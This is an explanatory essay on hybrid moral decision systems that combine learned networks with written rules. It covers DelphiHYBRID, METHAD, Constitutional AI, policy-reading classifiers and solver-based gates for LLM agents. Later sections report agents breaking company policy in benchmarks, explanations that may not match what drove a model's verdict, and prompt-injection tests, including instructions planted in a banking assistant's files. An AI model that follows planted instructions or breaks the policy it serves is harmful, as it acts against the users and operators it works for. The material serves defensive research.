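The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the unstated moral system that most thoughtful people use. The system's ten principles cover acts such as killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving. Jiang and colleagues say that other rule sets would also work, and that they chose Gert's theory to show that the method is feasible.

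A sentence about shooting a bear doesn't mention pain or protection, so the program has to infer them using COMET, a language model trained on 1.33 million pieces of common-sense knowledge. From "kills a bear", COMET can infer that the person needed a gun, wanted protection and seems brave. It generates five inferences for each of 11 types of relation. The program then counts the morally significant terms and applies rules to the counts. Under one rule, an event is probably neutral if the signs of protecting someone are stronger than the signs of killing.

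The rules look for significant terms in COMET's inferences, which is very different from deducing a verdict from "do not kill". The researchers identified these terms from a set of development examples, so a rule may miss a harm that COMET describes in other words. The rules are readable, but a reader also has to trust COMET's inferences.

For the bear, the judgements were:

| Source | What it judged | Result |
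| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi | The whole event | Negative |
| Delphi | The paraphrase | Neutral |
| Delphi | "Shooting a bear" | Negative |
| Delphi | "Save your child" | Positive |
| Rule on killing, version 1 | The event | Negative |
| Rule on killing, version 2 | The event | Neutral |
| Rule on causing pain | The event | Neutral |
| Rule on obeying the law | The event | Neutral |
| Rule on overall moral tone | The event | Neutral |

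The final verdict was neutral, although Delphi had rated the event itself negative. Even the two versions of the rule on killing disagreed.

### Finding the most consistent set

The solver uses *weighted maximum satisfiability*. Given statements that cannot all hold together, it finds the choice that satisfies the largest total weight. In DelphiHYBRID, it maximises:

Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + Σ *xᵢⱼ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of judgement *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the solver keeps that judgement and 0 if it doesn't. The second sum covers the pairs that clash, and *xᵢⱼ* is 1 unless the solver keeps both members of the pair. Delphi's judgements of the whole event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3. Its judgements of the parts have a weight of 1, as do the rules.

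Dropping a judgement therefore lowers the score by the judgement's weight and raises it by 1 for each clash with a judgement that stays. Dropping a rule's judgement raises the score overall if it clashes with at least two judgements that stay, but one of Delphi's judgements of the whole event must clash with at least four. If two judgements clash only with each other and one of them has a weight of 1, keeping both gives the same score as dropping that one. The "consistent" set can therefore still contain a contradiction, which the majority vote then has to settle.

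The rules also have more influence than their weights indicate, because Jiang and colleagues implemented each principle in several versions. One version might examine the whole event and another only a part. In their second example, "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi rated the whole event neutral. Nine of the other ten judgements were negative, and six of those nine came from three rules, each implemented in two versions. The verdict was rightly negative, but adding a third version of a rule would give it another vote without changing any stated weight.

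A simple count of all the judgements gives the same verdict in both examples, so neither shows what the solver contributes.

### What the tests found

Jiang and colleagues tested DelphiHYBRID on two sets of cases. The first contained morally charged queries that people had typed into the public demonstration and that were difficult for Delphi. For these, the majority view among five annotators counted as correct. The second was a sample from the Norm Bank, the collection on which Delphi was trained. Both tests sorted verdicts into two classes and scored only whether the class was correct.

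DelphiHYBRID was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on the difficult queries and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank sample. If these are percentage points, adding the rules increases overall accuracy only when difficult cases make up more than about 35% of the total. Few devices would face that many. However, approving a genocide is a much worse mistake than misjudging someone's manners. If an error on a difficult case is ten times as bad as an error on an ordinary one, the rules are worth adding once difficult cases exceed about 5%.

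The gain may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers chose the difficult queries partly because Delphi did badly on them, so a system with different errors would tend to do better on them even if it were no better in general. They also compared Delphi with the complete hybrid, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of the paraphrases.

The more serious problem is that the test treats the annotators' majority judgment as the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues wanted top-down principles to correct prejudices that crowdworkers share, but the test counts any such correction as an error.

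The clearest benefit is that an engineer can see where each judgement came from, find the judgements it conflicted with, and edit a rule. This doesn't explain why Delphi rated "shooting a bear" negative, but it shows how much that rating affected the verdict.

### A small case

A simpler version of the calculation shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a vet puts down a dog whose pain nobody can treat. The agent has four statements:

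- **Network:** this act is acceptable (weight 0.6).
- **Network:** killing, a component of the act, is wrong (0.95).
- **Rule:** this act is wrong (0.8).
- **Link:** an act with a wrong component is wrong (0.7).

They can't all be true. Here, the solver assigns a verdict to the act and to killing directly, without a final vote, and adds up the weights of the statements that each combination violates:

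| The act | Killing | Violated statements | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Network on the act | 0.6 |
| Acceptable | Wrong | Rule, link | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 |
| Wrong | Acceptable | Network on the act, network on killing | 0.6 + 0.95 = 1.55 |
| Acceptable | Acceptable | Network on killing, rule | 0.95 + 0.8 = 1.75 |

Calling both wrong violates the least, so the agent concludes that the vet acted wrongly. Most people would disagree.

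The procedure classifies the act as wrong unless the network's weight for "acceptable" exceeds 1.5. If that weight is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so even the maximum weight would not change the verdict on the vet's act. In that case, the procedure appears to weigh the network's output together with the rules, but the network's assessment of the whole act can never override them.

Deleting the rule wouldn't change the verdict either. Calling the act wrong would still carry a penalty of 0.6, and calling it acceptable would carry a penalty of 0.7 because that breaks the link. The network's judgement of killing would then override its own judgement of the act. The link is a doubtful moral claim, even though it looks like logic. By the same reasoning, surgery is wrong because it involves cutting someone open. A designer should therefore review the links as carefully as the rules.

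Part of the trouble comes from adding probabilities. When sources are independent, multiplying their odds, or equivalently adding their log-odds, makes more sense. If all four weights are converted to log-odds, the network needs a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) + ln(0.7/0.3), or about 2.23, to win, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.90. The network still loses at 0.6, but it would win at 0.95. This is an improvement, although two judgements from the same network are hardly independent.

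A designer can also make a rule absolute by giving it more weight than all the other statements combined. In the original example, any weight above 2.25 is enough. Giving the rules precedence is therefore an extreme form of joint weighing, which the designer can apply to one rule at a time.

### Where the weights come from

Jiang and colleagues chose the weights of 3, 1 and 1 because these values worked well on development data. This makes the system more accurate on similar cases, but it also means that the rules' influence depends on how well they help predict the crowd judgements they are supposed to restrain. If the rules often contradicted a common prejudice, tuning would tend to reduce their weight.

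Experts' decisions are another possible source. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a program that advises whether to carry out or continue a medical treatment. It uses three of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles: promoting the patient's welfare, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. Meier and colleagues left out the fourth, distributing resources justly, because countries disagree about what a fair distribution is. METHAD therefore can't account for a treatment's cost or another patient's greater need for the bed.

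METHAD is a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a small network in which people decide what each node represents and which nodes affect each other. It has 21 nodes and 54 connections. The user supplies 20 facts about the case, such as how likely the treatment is to prolong life and how capable the patient is of deciding. Each node then combines the values it receives:

*aᵢ* = *f*(Σ *wⱼᵢaⱼ*)

Here *aⱼ* is the value of a connected node, *wⱼᵢ* is the strength of the connection, and *f* is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The program repeats the calculation until the values settle. An output near 0 means strong opposition to the treatment, and one near 1 strong support.

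The researchers used a genetic algorithm to learn the connection strengths. It started with random sets of strengths, kept those whose recommendations came closest to the experts' answers, and combined and mutated them to make the next generation. The researchers used 69 cases from published collections. When a book gave no solution for a case, ethicists from their institute specified what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide.

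They trained the program on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits and ten training runs for each. With 0.5 as the dividing line, its recommendations matched the experts' as follows:

| Type of case | Number | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
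| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| **All** | **69** | **92%** | **75%** |

The overall result is respectable for such a small training set, but it would be a poor basis for letting the system act without supervision. The figure for mental health comes from only three cases, so it is weak evidence and more data are needed. Meier and colleagues also don't report how a simple strategy, such as always recommending treatment, would score, which makes it hard to judge how difficult the test was.

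### The patient who says no

METHAD's most revealing failure involved competent patients who refused highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who reject blood transfusions. METHAD consistently rated treatment for these patients 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the experts did. In many training cases, a large benefit with few side effects justified treatment, and the program had not learned that a competent patient's refusal can override that benefit.

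An example with two factors shows how this can happen. Suppose the benefit of treatment has a strength of 4, a competent refusal has a strength of −3, and both factors have their maximum value of 1. With the common function *f*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), the output is *f*(1), or about 0.73, so the program recommends treating the patient against her will. If the refusal has a strength of −6, the output falls to about 0.12. The program protects every competent refusal only if the strength of a refusal outweighs all the possible reasons for treatment combined.

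Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive. METHAD's test results were then best for refusals. But they added these cases after noticing the failure, so the result doesn't show how METHAD would handle another principle with too few training cases.

A written rule would have prevented the error. The paper illustrates the rule-based approach with such a rule, under which doctors should follow the preferences of any adult fully capable of consenting. Its main objections to such rules are that they deal only in true and false, and that covering every combination of factors would take a long and convoluted list. These are good reasons to use weights for many decisions, but they don't apply to one simple right that the designer wants to protect every time.

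Weights do help when the patient's capacity is in doubt. METHAD's users can rate a patient as fully, moderately or marginally capable, or as incapable. In the sketch, with a refusal strength of −6 and a capacity of 0.5, the output is *f*(4 − 3), which is again about 0.73. The patient's wishes still affect the output but no longer decide it. A hybrid could let the rule decide when capacity is clear and use the learned weights when it isn't.

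### Learning from consequences

The weights could also change with experience. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2023) propose this in *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*. They start from dual-process theory, which attributes moral judgement to two kinds of thinking. In their model, an agent can follow moral rules or compare costs and benefits, and it learns how much weight to give each. They report that a large online experiment confirmed the model's predictions about how people learn.

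In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) ran four experiments with 2,328 participants. Each participant faced 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule prescribed one choice and cost–benefit reasoning the other, and saw the consequences of each decision before making the next. People shifted towards whichever strategy had produced better results, and many seemed to learn about the strategy in general rather than about particular actions. According to the preprint, the learning also affected donation decisions and moral convictions outside the experiment.

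This is good evidence that people adjust how much they rely on rules. It doesn't show that they should, or that a machine would decide well if it copied them. Maier and colleagues suggest that the architecture could make AI decisions safer, but testing that is different from testing whether it matches human learning.

One danger is that an agent that learns from outcomes may abandon its rules for no good reason after a single freak accident. Suppose a simple learner gives each strategy a value, starting at 0, and after each decision moves the chosen strategy's value 20% of the way towards the outcome. After three good outcomes of +1, the value of following rules is about 0.49. One disaster of −10 then reduces it to about −1.61, and the agent stops following its rules.

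Whether a learner makes this mistake depends on how it learns. A *model-free* learner, like the one in this example, attaches a value directly to each strategy, while a *model-based* learner works out what each strategy would normally lead to. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* examines which method people use, with a 125-trial task in which each choice led to a common or rare intermediate step before the outcome. A home-care assistant would need something closer to the model-based method, because serious harms are rare and a single bad night is weak evidence about a rule.

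A more basic objection is that someone has to score the consequences before the agent can learn from them, so the agent is using cost–benefit reasoning to decide how much weight cost–benefit reasoning deserves. If the assistant breaks a patient's confidence and nothing bad follows, it gives the privacy rule less weight, but a defender of the rule would say the patient was wronged anyway. The designer could subtract points for each breach, but the size of that penalty would then determine what the agent learned.

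### Leaving the decision to a person

Meier and colleagues don't intend METHAD to run unsupervised in the foreseeable future, and they want people to be able to override or appeal its decisions. They also suggest that outputs near the middle of the scale can show which cases need more scrutiny. Checking those cases might have caught many of the wrongly handled refusals. If the experts' answer was 0, the program's output would have been between 0.3 and 0.6, close enough to 0.5 to justify a second look.

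A reviewer needs to see why the network and the rules disagree. Jiang and colleagues point out that DelphiHYBRID's graph of judgements can itself be the output when nobody needs a single verdict. For the vet, the graph would show that the network rates the act as acceptable but killing as wrong. The reviewer could then see that the question is whether ending the dog's pain justifies killing it. The answer could become a new exception in the rule base, so that the same disagreement doesn't recur.

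Reviewers have to be able to handle the number of referrals. If 500 patients each refuse one tablet a week and the network and the rules disagree in 10% of cases, reviewers will receive 50 referrals a week. The assistant also has to do something while it waits for a reviewer, such as asking the patient whether she still feels dizzy, which is useful whether the network or the rules are right.

Joint weighing may be more useful for choosing which disagreements to refer to a reviewer than for settling them. In the vet's case, the best combination scored 0.6 and the best one with the opposite verdict scored 1.5, a gap of 0.9. The designer could have the assistant act when the gap is large and consult a reviewer when the gap is small or the possible harm is serious. A few rules, such as respecting a clearly competent person's refusal of treatment, should stay outside the calculation.

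## Using language models to read and apply written rules

DelphiHYBRID uses a parser, GPT-3, COMET, Delphi and a solver to compare one sentence with ten moral principles. A single current language model can perform most of their functions. The designer of the home-care assistant could give such a model the two rules in plain English, along with the evening's conversation and the patient's records. The model could then answer that the patient is competent, that a third missed dose of heart medicine makes serious harm likely, and that the assistant should therefore alert the nurse under Rule 2. Nobody would have to list the morally relevant facts, label training cases or translate the rules into logic.

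When a written rule refers to "likely" harm, the designer doesn't set how probable the harm must be. That threshold is somewhere in the model's parameters. The designer can write a figure into the rule, such as "at least one in eleven", but the model may not apply it accurately.

Developers combine written rules with language models in three ways:

| Where the rules are | What applies them to a case | How someone changes a rule |
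| --- | --- | --- |
| In the training process | The network's parameters | Edit the document and train again |
| In the model's input | The network, which receives them with the case | Edit the text |
| In a separate program | The program, using facts about the case | Edit the formal rule and check that it means what the written one means |

### Rules that shape training

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. The original "constitution" was a list of principles in ordinary language, and the training had five steps:

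1. The model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply.
2. The model criticises its answer in the light of one of the principles, then rewrites it.
3. Engineers train the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The retrained model produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the one that fits a principle better.
5. These choices train a scoring model, and its scores become the reward for reinforcement learning.

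People wrote the principles, but a model supplied the judgments about harmful answers, which had previously required many human labellers.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, use narrower rules. Researchers wrote short statements that could be true or false of an answer, such as "the answer is judgmental", and specified which ones should hold for each type of request. A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and training then uses a combined reward:

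*R* + Σ *wᵢφᵢ*

Here *R* is the usual reward for a helpful answer, *φᵢ* is a number based on the estimated probabilities, and *wᵢ* is its weight. The result is one more payoff, although the method resembles a network supplying facts to a rule base. If the weights are too small, the reward for a very helpful answer can outweigh a broken rule.

Neither method requires the finished model to know the text of its rules. *Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI published in December 2024, trains the model to recall them:

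1. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety policy. It writes out its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then answers.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and engineers keep the good ones.
3. Engineers remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. It has to learn the policy's content to reproduce them.
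4. In reinforcement learning, a model with access to the policy scores new answers. It doesn't see the reasoning, so that training doesn't reward reasoning that merely looks good.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company's main reasoning models now learn its safety policies directly, which has made them safer in several respects than their non-reasoning predecessors.

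### The documents behind current models

The rules have also become much longer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) runs to over 35,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude's new constitution*. Anyone can read it, but Guarini would probably consider it too long to be surveyable. It replaced a 2023 constitution that drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*. The new constitution applies to the company's general-access models, and Anthropic says that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

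Much of Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains the company's reasons, in the hope that the model will apply them to situations nobody foresaw. It also contains a few fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, 2026). Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* reports that Anthropic uses the document to generate training data and rank responses. Such a prohibition resembles a rule with an overriding weight, but it constrains the model only as far as the model has learned it in training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* acknowledges that the model's outputs may not always live up to the document.

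Willison also describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its instructions. An Anthropic employee confirmed that the company had used the document in training. A model can therefore retain a text well enough to repeat much of it. This is weaker evidence that the model follows the text, since people can also recite rules they don't follow.

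OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework", although it is written in ordinary language. The company revises it often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how assistants should handle false premises, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed guidance for older models that didn't reason.

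The Model Spec's explicit priorities mostly rank the sources of instructions. Since September 2025 the order has been Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline, with Root covering the parts that no conversation can override. Suppose the home-care assistant runs on such a model. If its manufacturer tells it to report dangerous refusals and the patient asks it not to, the manufacturer's instruction prevails because a developer outranks a user. But if the manufacturer wrote both the privacy rule and the alert rule, the two have the same rank, so the order doesn't settle the conflict.

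### Rules that the model reads with the case

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of openly available models that take a written policy and a piece of content as input, and output a classification of the content under that policy along with their reasoning. A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and never receives the policy that the labellers followed, so changing the policy requires new labels and more training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the designer can edit the policy and run the model again without retraining it.

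OpenAI first built a similar tool, Safety Reasoner, for internal use. It trained that model with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded it for matching experts' judgments. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models on three tests:

| Model | Every policy right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
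| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged items that break the policy with the share of violations that the model finds.

The low figures in the first column come from a strict test. The model receives several policies at once and scores a point only if it classifies the text correctly under all of them. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each. An error rate of about 14% per policy would still be high for a home-care assistant whose two rules both matter every evening. The comparison dates from 2025, and OpenAI has released stronger general models since.

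OpenAI reports two main limits. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy, so the method is most attractive when labels are scarce or the rules change often. Reasoning from the policy is also slow and expensive. OpenAI says safety reasoning took up to 16% of its total computing power in some recent launches. To reduce this in areas such as biology and self-harm, it first runs small, fast classifiers that pick out relevant content, then has Safety Reasoner review only that. A home-care assistant could similarly call the larger model only when a patient seems to be refusing something.

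The text a model is judging can also interfere with how it applies the policy. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system instructions prohibited a phrase and a user's message tried to get the model to produce it anyway. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model passed 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both worse than the models they were built from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, which it doesn't recommend for these models, so the figures don't measure their accuracy as classifiers. But they are a reason to test any model that applies a written policy on texts that contain instructions, such as a message from a relative saying that the privacy rule no longer applies.

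### How a policy reader misjudges cases

Independent evidence comes from Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether 160 of an agent's actions complied. They compared its verdicts with those of a program running hand-written rules. On the clauses that the program covered, the two disagreed 77 times out of 159, and the researchers used the records of each conversation to find out why:

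- In 30 cases, the model had the facts wrong. For example, it decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline.
- In 43 cases, the policy had more than one reasonable reading. In 24 of these, the question was whether one "yes" from a customer covers a whole batch of changes or only the first.
- In 3 cases, the program was wrong.
- One case remained unresolved.

The model was therefore wrong about recorded facts in about a fifth of the cases, even though it had the whole conversation. That rate wouldn't hold for ordinary traffic, because the sample was chosen to include many suspected violations. The result also comes from a 2025 model, Sonnet 4.5. The second group of cases would remain even if the model read perfectly, because better arithmetic can't determine what the policy's author meant by "confirm".

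*PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a more elaborate policy-reading checker for agents. It calls the checker a "probabilistic aid" and warns against making it the only control on high-stakes actions.

### Rules held in formal logic

The third arrangement keeps the rules in a separate program. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, built one around Z3, a *solver* that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Before an agent changes anything, such as cancelling a flight, the system goes through four steps:

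1. **Proposal.** The agent proposes the cancellation.
2. **Facts.** A language model extracts the details that the rules need, such as the time of booking, from the conversation and the proposal.
3. **Logic.** The program adds these facts to the formal rules, along with the statement that the rules allow the cancellation.
4. **Verdict.** If everything can be true together, the cancellation goes ahead. If not, the program blocks it and returns the conflicting statements to the agent, which may revise its plan up to three times.

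This is a governor, with a language model supplying the facts. Two other systems differ mainly in where the facts come from. Yu and colleagues' gate takes them only from the agent's tool results and the customer's messages, not from the agent's claims. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and take the facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events.

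All three groups tested their systems on τ²-bench:

| System | Setting | Rule-breaking without the check | With the check | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winston and colleagues | Airline | About half of state-changing calls | 29% | Slightly more |
| Yu and colleagues | Airline | 66.3% of state-changing calls | 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Retail | 30.8% of state-changing calls | 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
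| Sankar and colleagues | Airline, retail and telecom | At least 33 calls | 0 calls | 72.7% → 70.9% |

A "state-changing call" is an action that alters a record, such as a refund. The rows aren't comparable because each group defined a violation differently and used different models. Winston and colleagues seem to check the agent's actions against the ones the benchmark expects, so some of their 29% may have been mistakes that broke no rule.

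Sankar and colleagues counted violations of the same formal rules that their system enforces, so the zero in the last row is of limited informative value. When they used a language model to look for breaches of the full written policy, it flagged 9.7% of conversations produced without the check and 6.5% of those produced with it. Some of these flags may be wrong, but the formal rules also left out part of the policy. Yu and colleagues avoided the circularity by measuring violations with a separate set of hand-written rules.

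Checking each action separately can still let an agent get into a position with no permitted way out, as Pac-Man did in the corridor. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks the agent's whole plan in advance. The system rejects the plan unless it can prove that every possible way of carrying it out follows the policy and doesn't get stuck. The proof depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does.

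### Translating the policy

Someone has to turn the written policy into logic before any of this works. Winston and colleagues tried four methods on a 1,242-word airline policy:

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A language model writes the logic directly | Syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules |
| The model also receives the solver's error messages and repairs its work | 50–60 lines that run but omit many essential rules |
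| A commercial automated-reasoning tool from Amazon | About 600 lines covering roughly 95% of the policy, according to a language model, but many rules are too loose |
| The same tool with special instructions and manual corrections | The version used in the experiment |

A loose rule is easy to overlook because it reads well. One of theirs allowed a cancellation if the customer had booked within the last 24 hours, but didn't forbid it otherwise. Suppose the home-care assistant has this rule:

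- serious harm is likely → the assistant may alert the nurse

If serious harm is unlikely, the rule implies nothing about alerts. The solver is free to treat "the assistant may alert the nurse" as true, so it permits an alert about a vitamin tablet. The designer needs the arrow to point the other way as well:

- the assistant may alert the nurse → serious harm is likely

People usually understand "you may cancel within 24 hours" to exclude later cancellations, but a solver works only with what the statement implies.

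The solver can also fill in missing facts in any consistent way, so if nobody supplies the risk of harm, it can treat the risk as high and let the alert through. Winston and colleagues reduce this danger by listing the facts that the language model must supply for each kind of action. The Lean system instead blocks an action if a required fact is missing. That suits payments but would be dangerous for the home-care assistant, which would fail to call the nurse whenever a patient's record was incomplete.

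Yu and colleagues measured how often translations fail. Their language model produced unusable rules even though it could choose only from a fixed list of conditions. From "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation", it derived a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had proved their identity. This included the two tools that check identity, so no conversation could have continued. A simple program found similar structural faults in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop, and repaired or rejected them. In a separate test without the program's checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules could never have worked. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

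A rule can also run correctly but misstate the instruction it came from. One instruction for a telephone company's agent was to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a rule that forbids requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The researchers caught the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in conversations where the agent had completed its task.

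*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A model translated the airline policy into 16 prohibitions in a single attempt, and these gave the right answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. This suggests that a model can translate a policy well when the policy is fairly precise, although a small set of tests can miss unusual cases.

Moral rules are rarely that precise. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports translation accuracy of 96.4% and 100% on two collections of requirements, after removing about 48% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. With real driving law, the main obstacle was that the formal language lacked suitable basic terms for what the law describes. A designer would face the same problem with "competent" and "serious harm".

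### False alarms

A blocked action is a false alarm if the policy allowed it. Winston and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but their agent also made fewer correct changes with the checker on, which suggests there were some false alarms.

Yu and colleagues examined 109 actions that their rules would have refused in conversations where the unguarded agent had completed its task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 57 of these as permissible, but the records showed that it was wrong about six. Another three were false alarms, in which the rules blocked a change to a passenger's cabin because they did not distinguish it from a change of flight. The researchers found a fourth false alarm that the model had missed.

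Whether the remaining 48 refusals were false alarms depends on whether a customer's "yes" covers one change or a whole batch. If each change needs its own confirmation, at least 4 of the 109 refusals were false alarms (about 4%). If one "yes" is enough, at least 52 were (about 48%). The formal rules behave the same way in both cases, so we can't know the false-alarm rate until someone decides what the policy means.

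Strict rules about where a fact comes from cause other false alarms. Yu and colleagues also tested their gate on a simulated banking assistant whose files contained instructions planted by an attacker. The attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the gate and never with it. One rule allowed payments only to people the customer had named or paid before. When a customer asked the assistant to pay a bill, the gate blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. When there was no attack, the assistant completed 70.8% of its tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it. The sample was too small to be sure that this difference was real, but in other settings the gate reduced task completion by up to 76 percentage points.

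### Do all three arrangements count as hybrids?

A hybrid has to consult its rules when it makes a decision, so training a model on written rules does not by itself make it a hybrid. Deleting every copy of the constitution would not change how the trained models behave. A model trained with deliberative alignment is harder to classify because it may recall the policy while reasoning. However, what it recalls can differ from the published text, and an amendment has no effect until the next round of training.

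Tennant and colleagues use "hybrid" more broadly and also count moral rewards as a hybrid method. They place methods on a continuum from fixed rules to pure learning, with training on written principles in the middle. This classification does little to help a nurse who wants to know which rule produced last night's decision.

A policy-reading classifier qualifies as a hybrid, but only weakly. Its rules are present as text when it makes a decision, and editing them can change the verdict, but the network also determines whether to follow them. *Position* (2026), which argues for symbolic checks on neural reasoning, says that a language model may translate a problem into logic without weakening the guarantee on the final check, but that correctness becomes probabilistic if a trained network does the checking. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly objects that an agent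 can misinterpret or ignore the rules in its instructions, or be manipulated.

Letting the network apply the rules allows it to use the whole context of a conversation without a fixed list of terms. For example, when a patient says that the last tablet made her fall, a rule such as "tell the nurse about anything that could put the patient in danger" is enough for a language model to react.

Training the rules into a model may make them harder to remove. Tennant and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Railton's argument that ethical reasoning is harder to remove if an agent learns it together with its other abilities than if a designer adds it on top. But they also mention evidence against relying on this, which suggests that later safety training may add only a thin layer over an unchanged model.

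The main objection is that the reason a model states may not be the one that determined its verdict. When a rule program records that it applied Rule 2, the record describes the calculation that produced the result. A language model generates both its explanation and its verdict, and nothing guarantees that one depends on the other. It could write that serious harm is likely when the mere mention of a heart medicine determined its verdict. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy it was asked to interpret. Using one network to read the facts and apply the rules also brings back the flattening problem that Jahn and colleagues describe, since it is hard to tell a misread fact from a misapplied rule.

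Separate rules are also faster and cheaper to run. Yu and colleagues compared their gate with the kind of policy-reading checker described above. The agents completed similar numbers of tasks, but conversations took 74% longer with the checker, which had to call a language model before every change. When the researchers replaced the checker's model with one small enough to run locally, the agent completed only 16% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32% with the gate. A home-care device that keeps medical conversations off the internet might have to use a small local model.

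However, much of the airline and banking systems' reliability comes from the kind of facts they use. A database records when a customer booked a flight, and a log can show that a patient has refused her medicine three days in a row. Someone or something still has to judge whether she is confused tonight, because no database records that.

*Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language that allows such judgments. A formal pattern specifies which sequences of actions an agent may take, and conditions in the pattern can be ordinary-language questions that a language model answers. For the home-care assistant, the program would handle the order of events and the priority of Rule 2 over Rule 1, while the model would answer only "Is this patient confused?" and "Is serious harm likely?" If the assistant failed to call the nurse, she could look up both answers and check whether either was wrong.

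## How hybrids fail and how to test for it

The assistant's log shows whether it judged a patient to be confused or serious harm to be likely, but a nurse will check it only if something prompts her to. When the assistant wrongly judges harm unlikely, it raises no alert, so nobody has a reason to check. Designers therefore have to find such failures before the assistant is used with patients. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a hybrid can score well even when several of its parts are wrong.

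### Errors that pass from the network to the rules

A rule base treats every fact it receives as true. Suppose a rule depends on three facts and the network gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are right in about 86% of cases (0.95³), so the rule uses at least one false fact in roughly one case in seven. With ten facts, all of them are right only about 60% of the time.

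Real errors are rarely independent. A mumbled sentence can make the network wrong about both the refusal and the patient's competence. All three facts would be right 95% of the time if errors about them always fell on the same cases, and 85% of the time if no two errors ever fell on the same case.

Many of these errors are harmless. In the refused-dose example, a mistake about competence never changes whether the assistant alerts the nurse. To find the errors that matter, a designer can run the rules twice on each test case, once with the network's facts and once with the correct ones, and count how often the decisions differ. The best remedy is to take facts from records wherever possible and ask the patient about any remaining fact that would change the decision.

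### Rare duties and false alarms

A duty that seldom arises produces mostly false alarms, even with a good classifier. Suppose 1% of refusals are dangerous. The classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones (its *sensitivity*) and correctly passes 95% of the harmless ones (its *specificity*). Out of 10,000 refusals:

- 100 are dangerous, and the classifier flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 are harmless, and the classifier flags 495 of them.

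Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are correct. On a test set in which half the refusals were dangerous, 95% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

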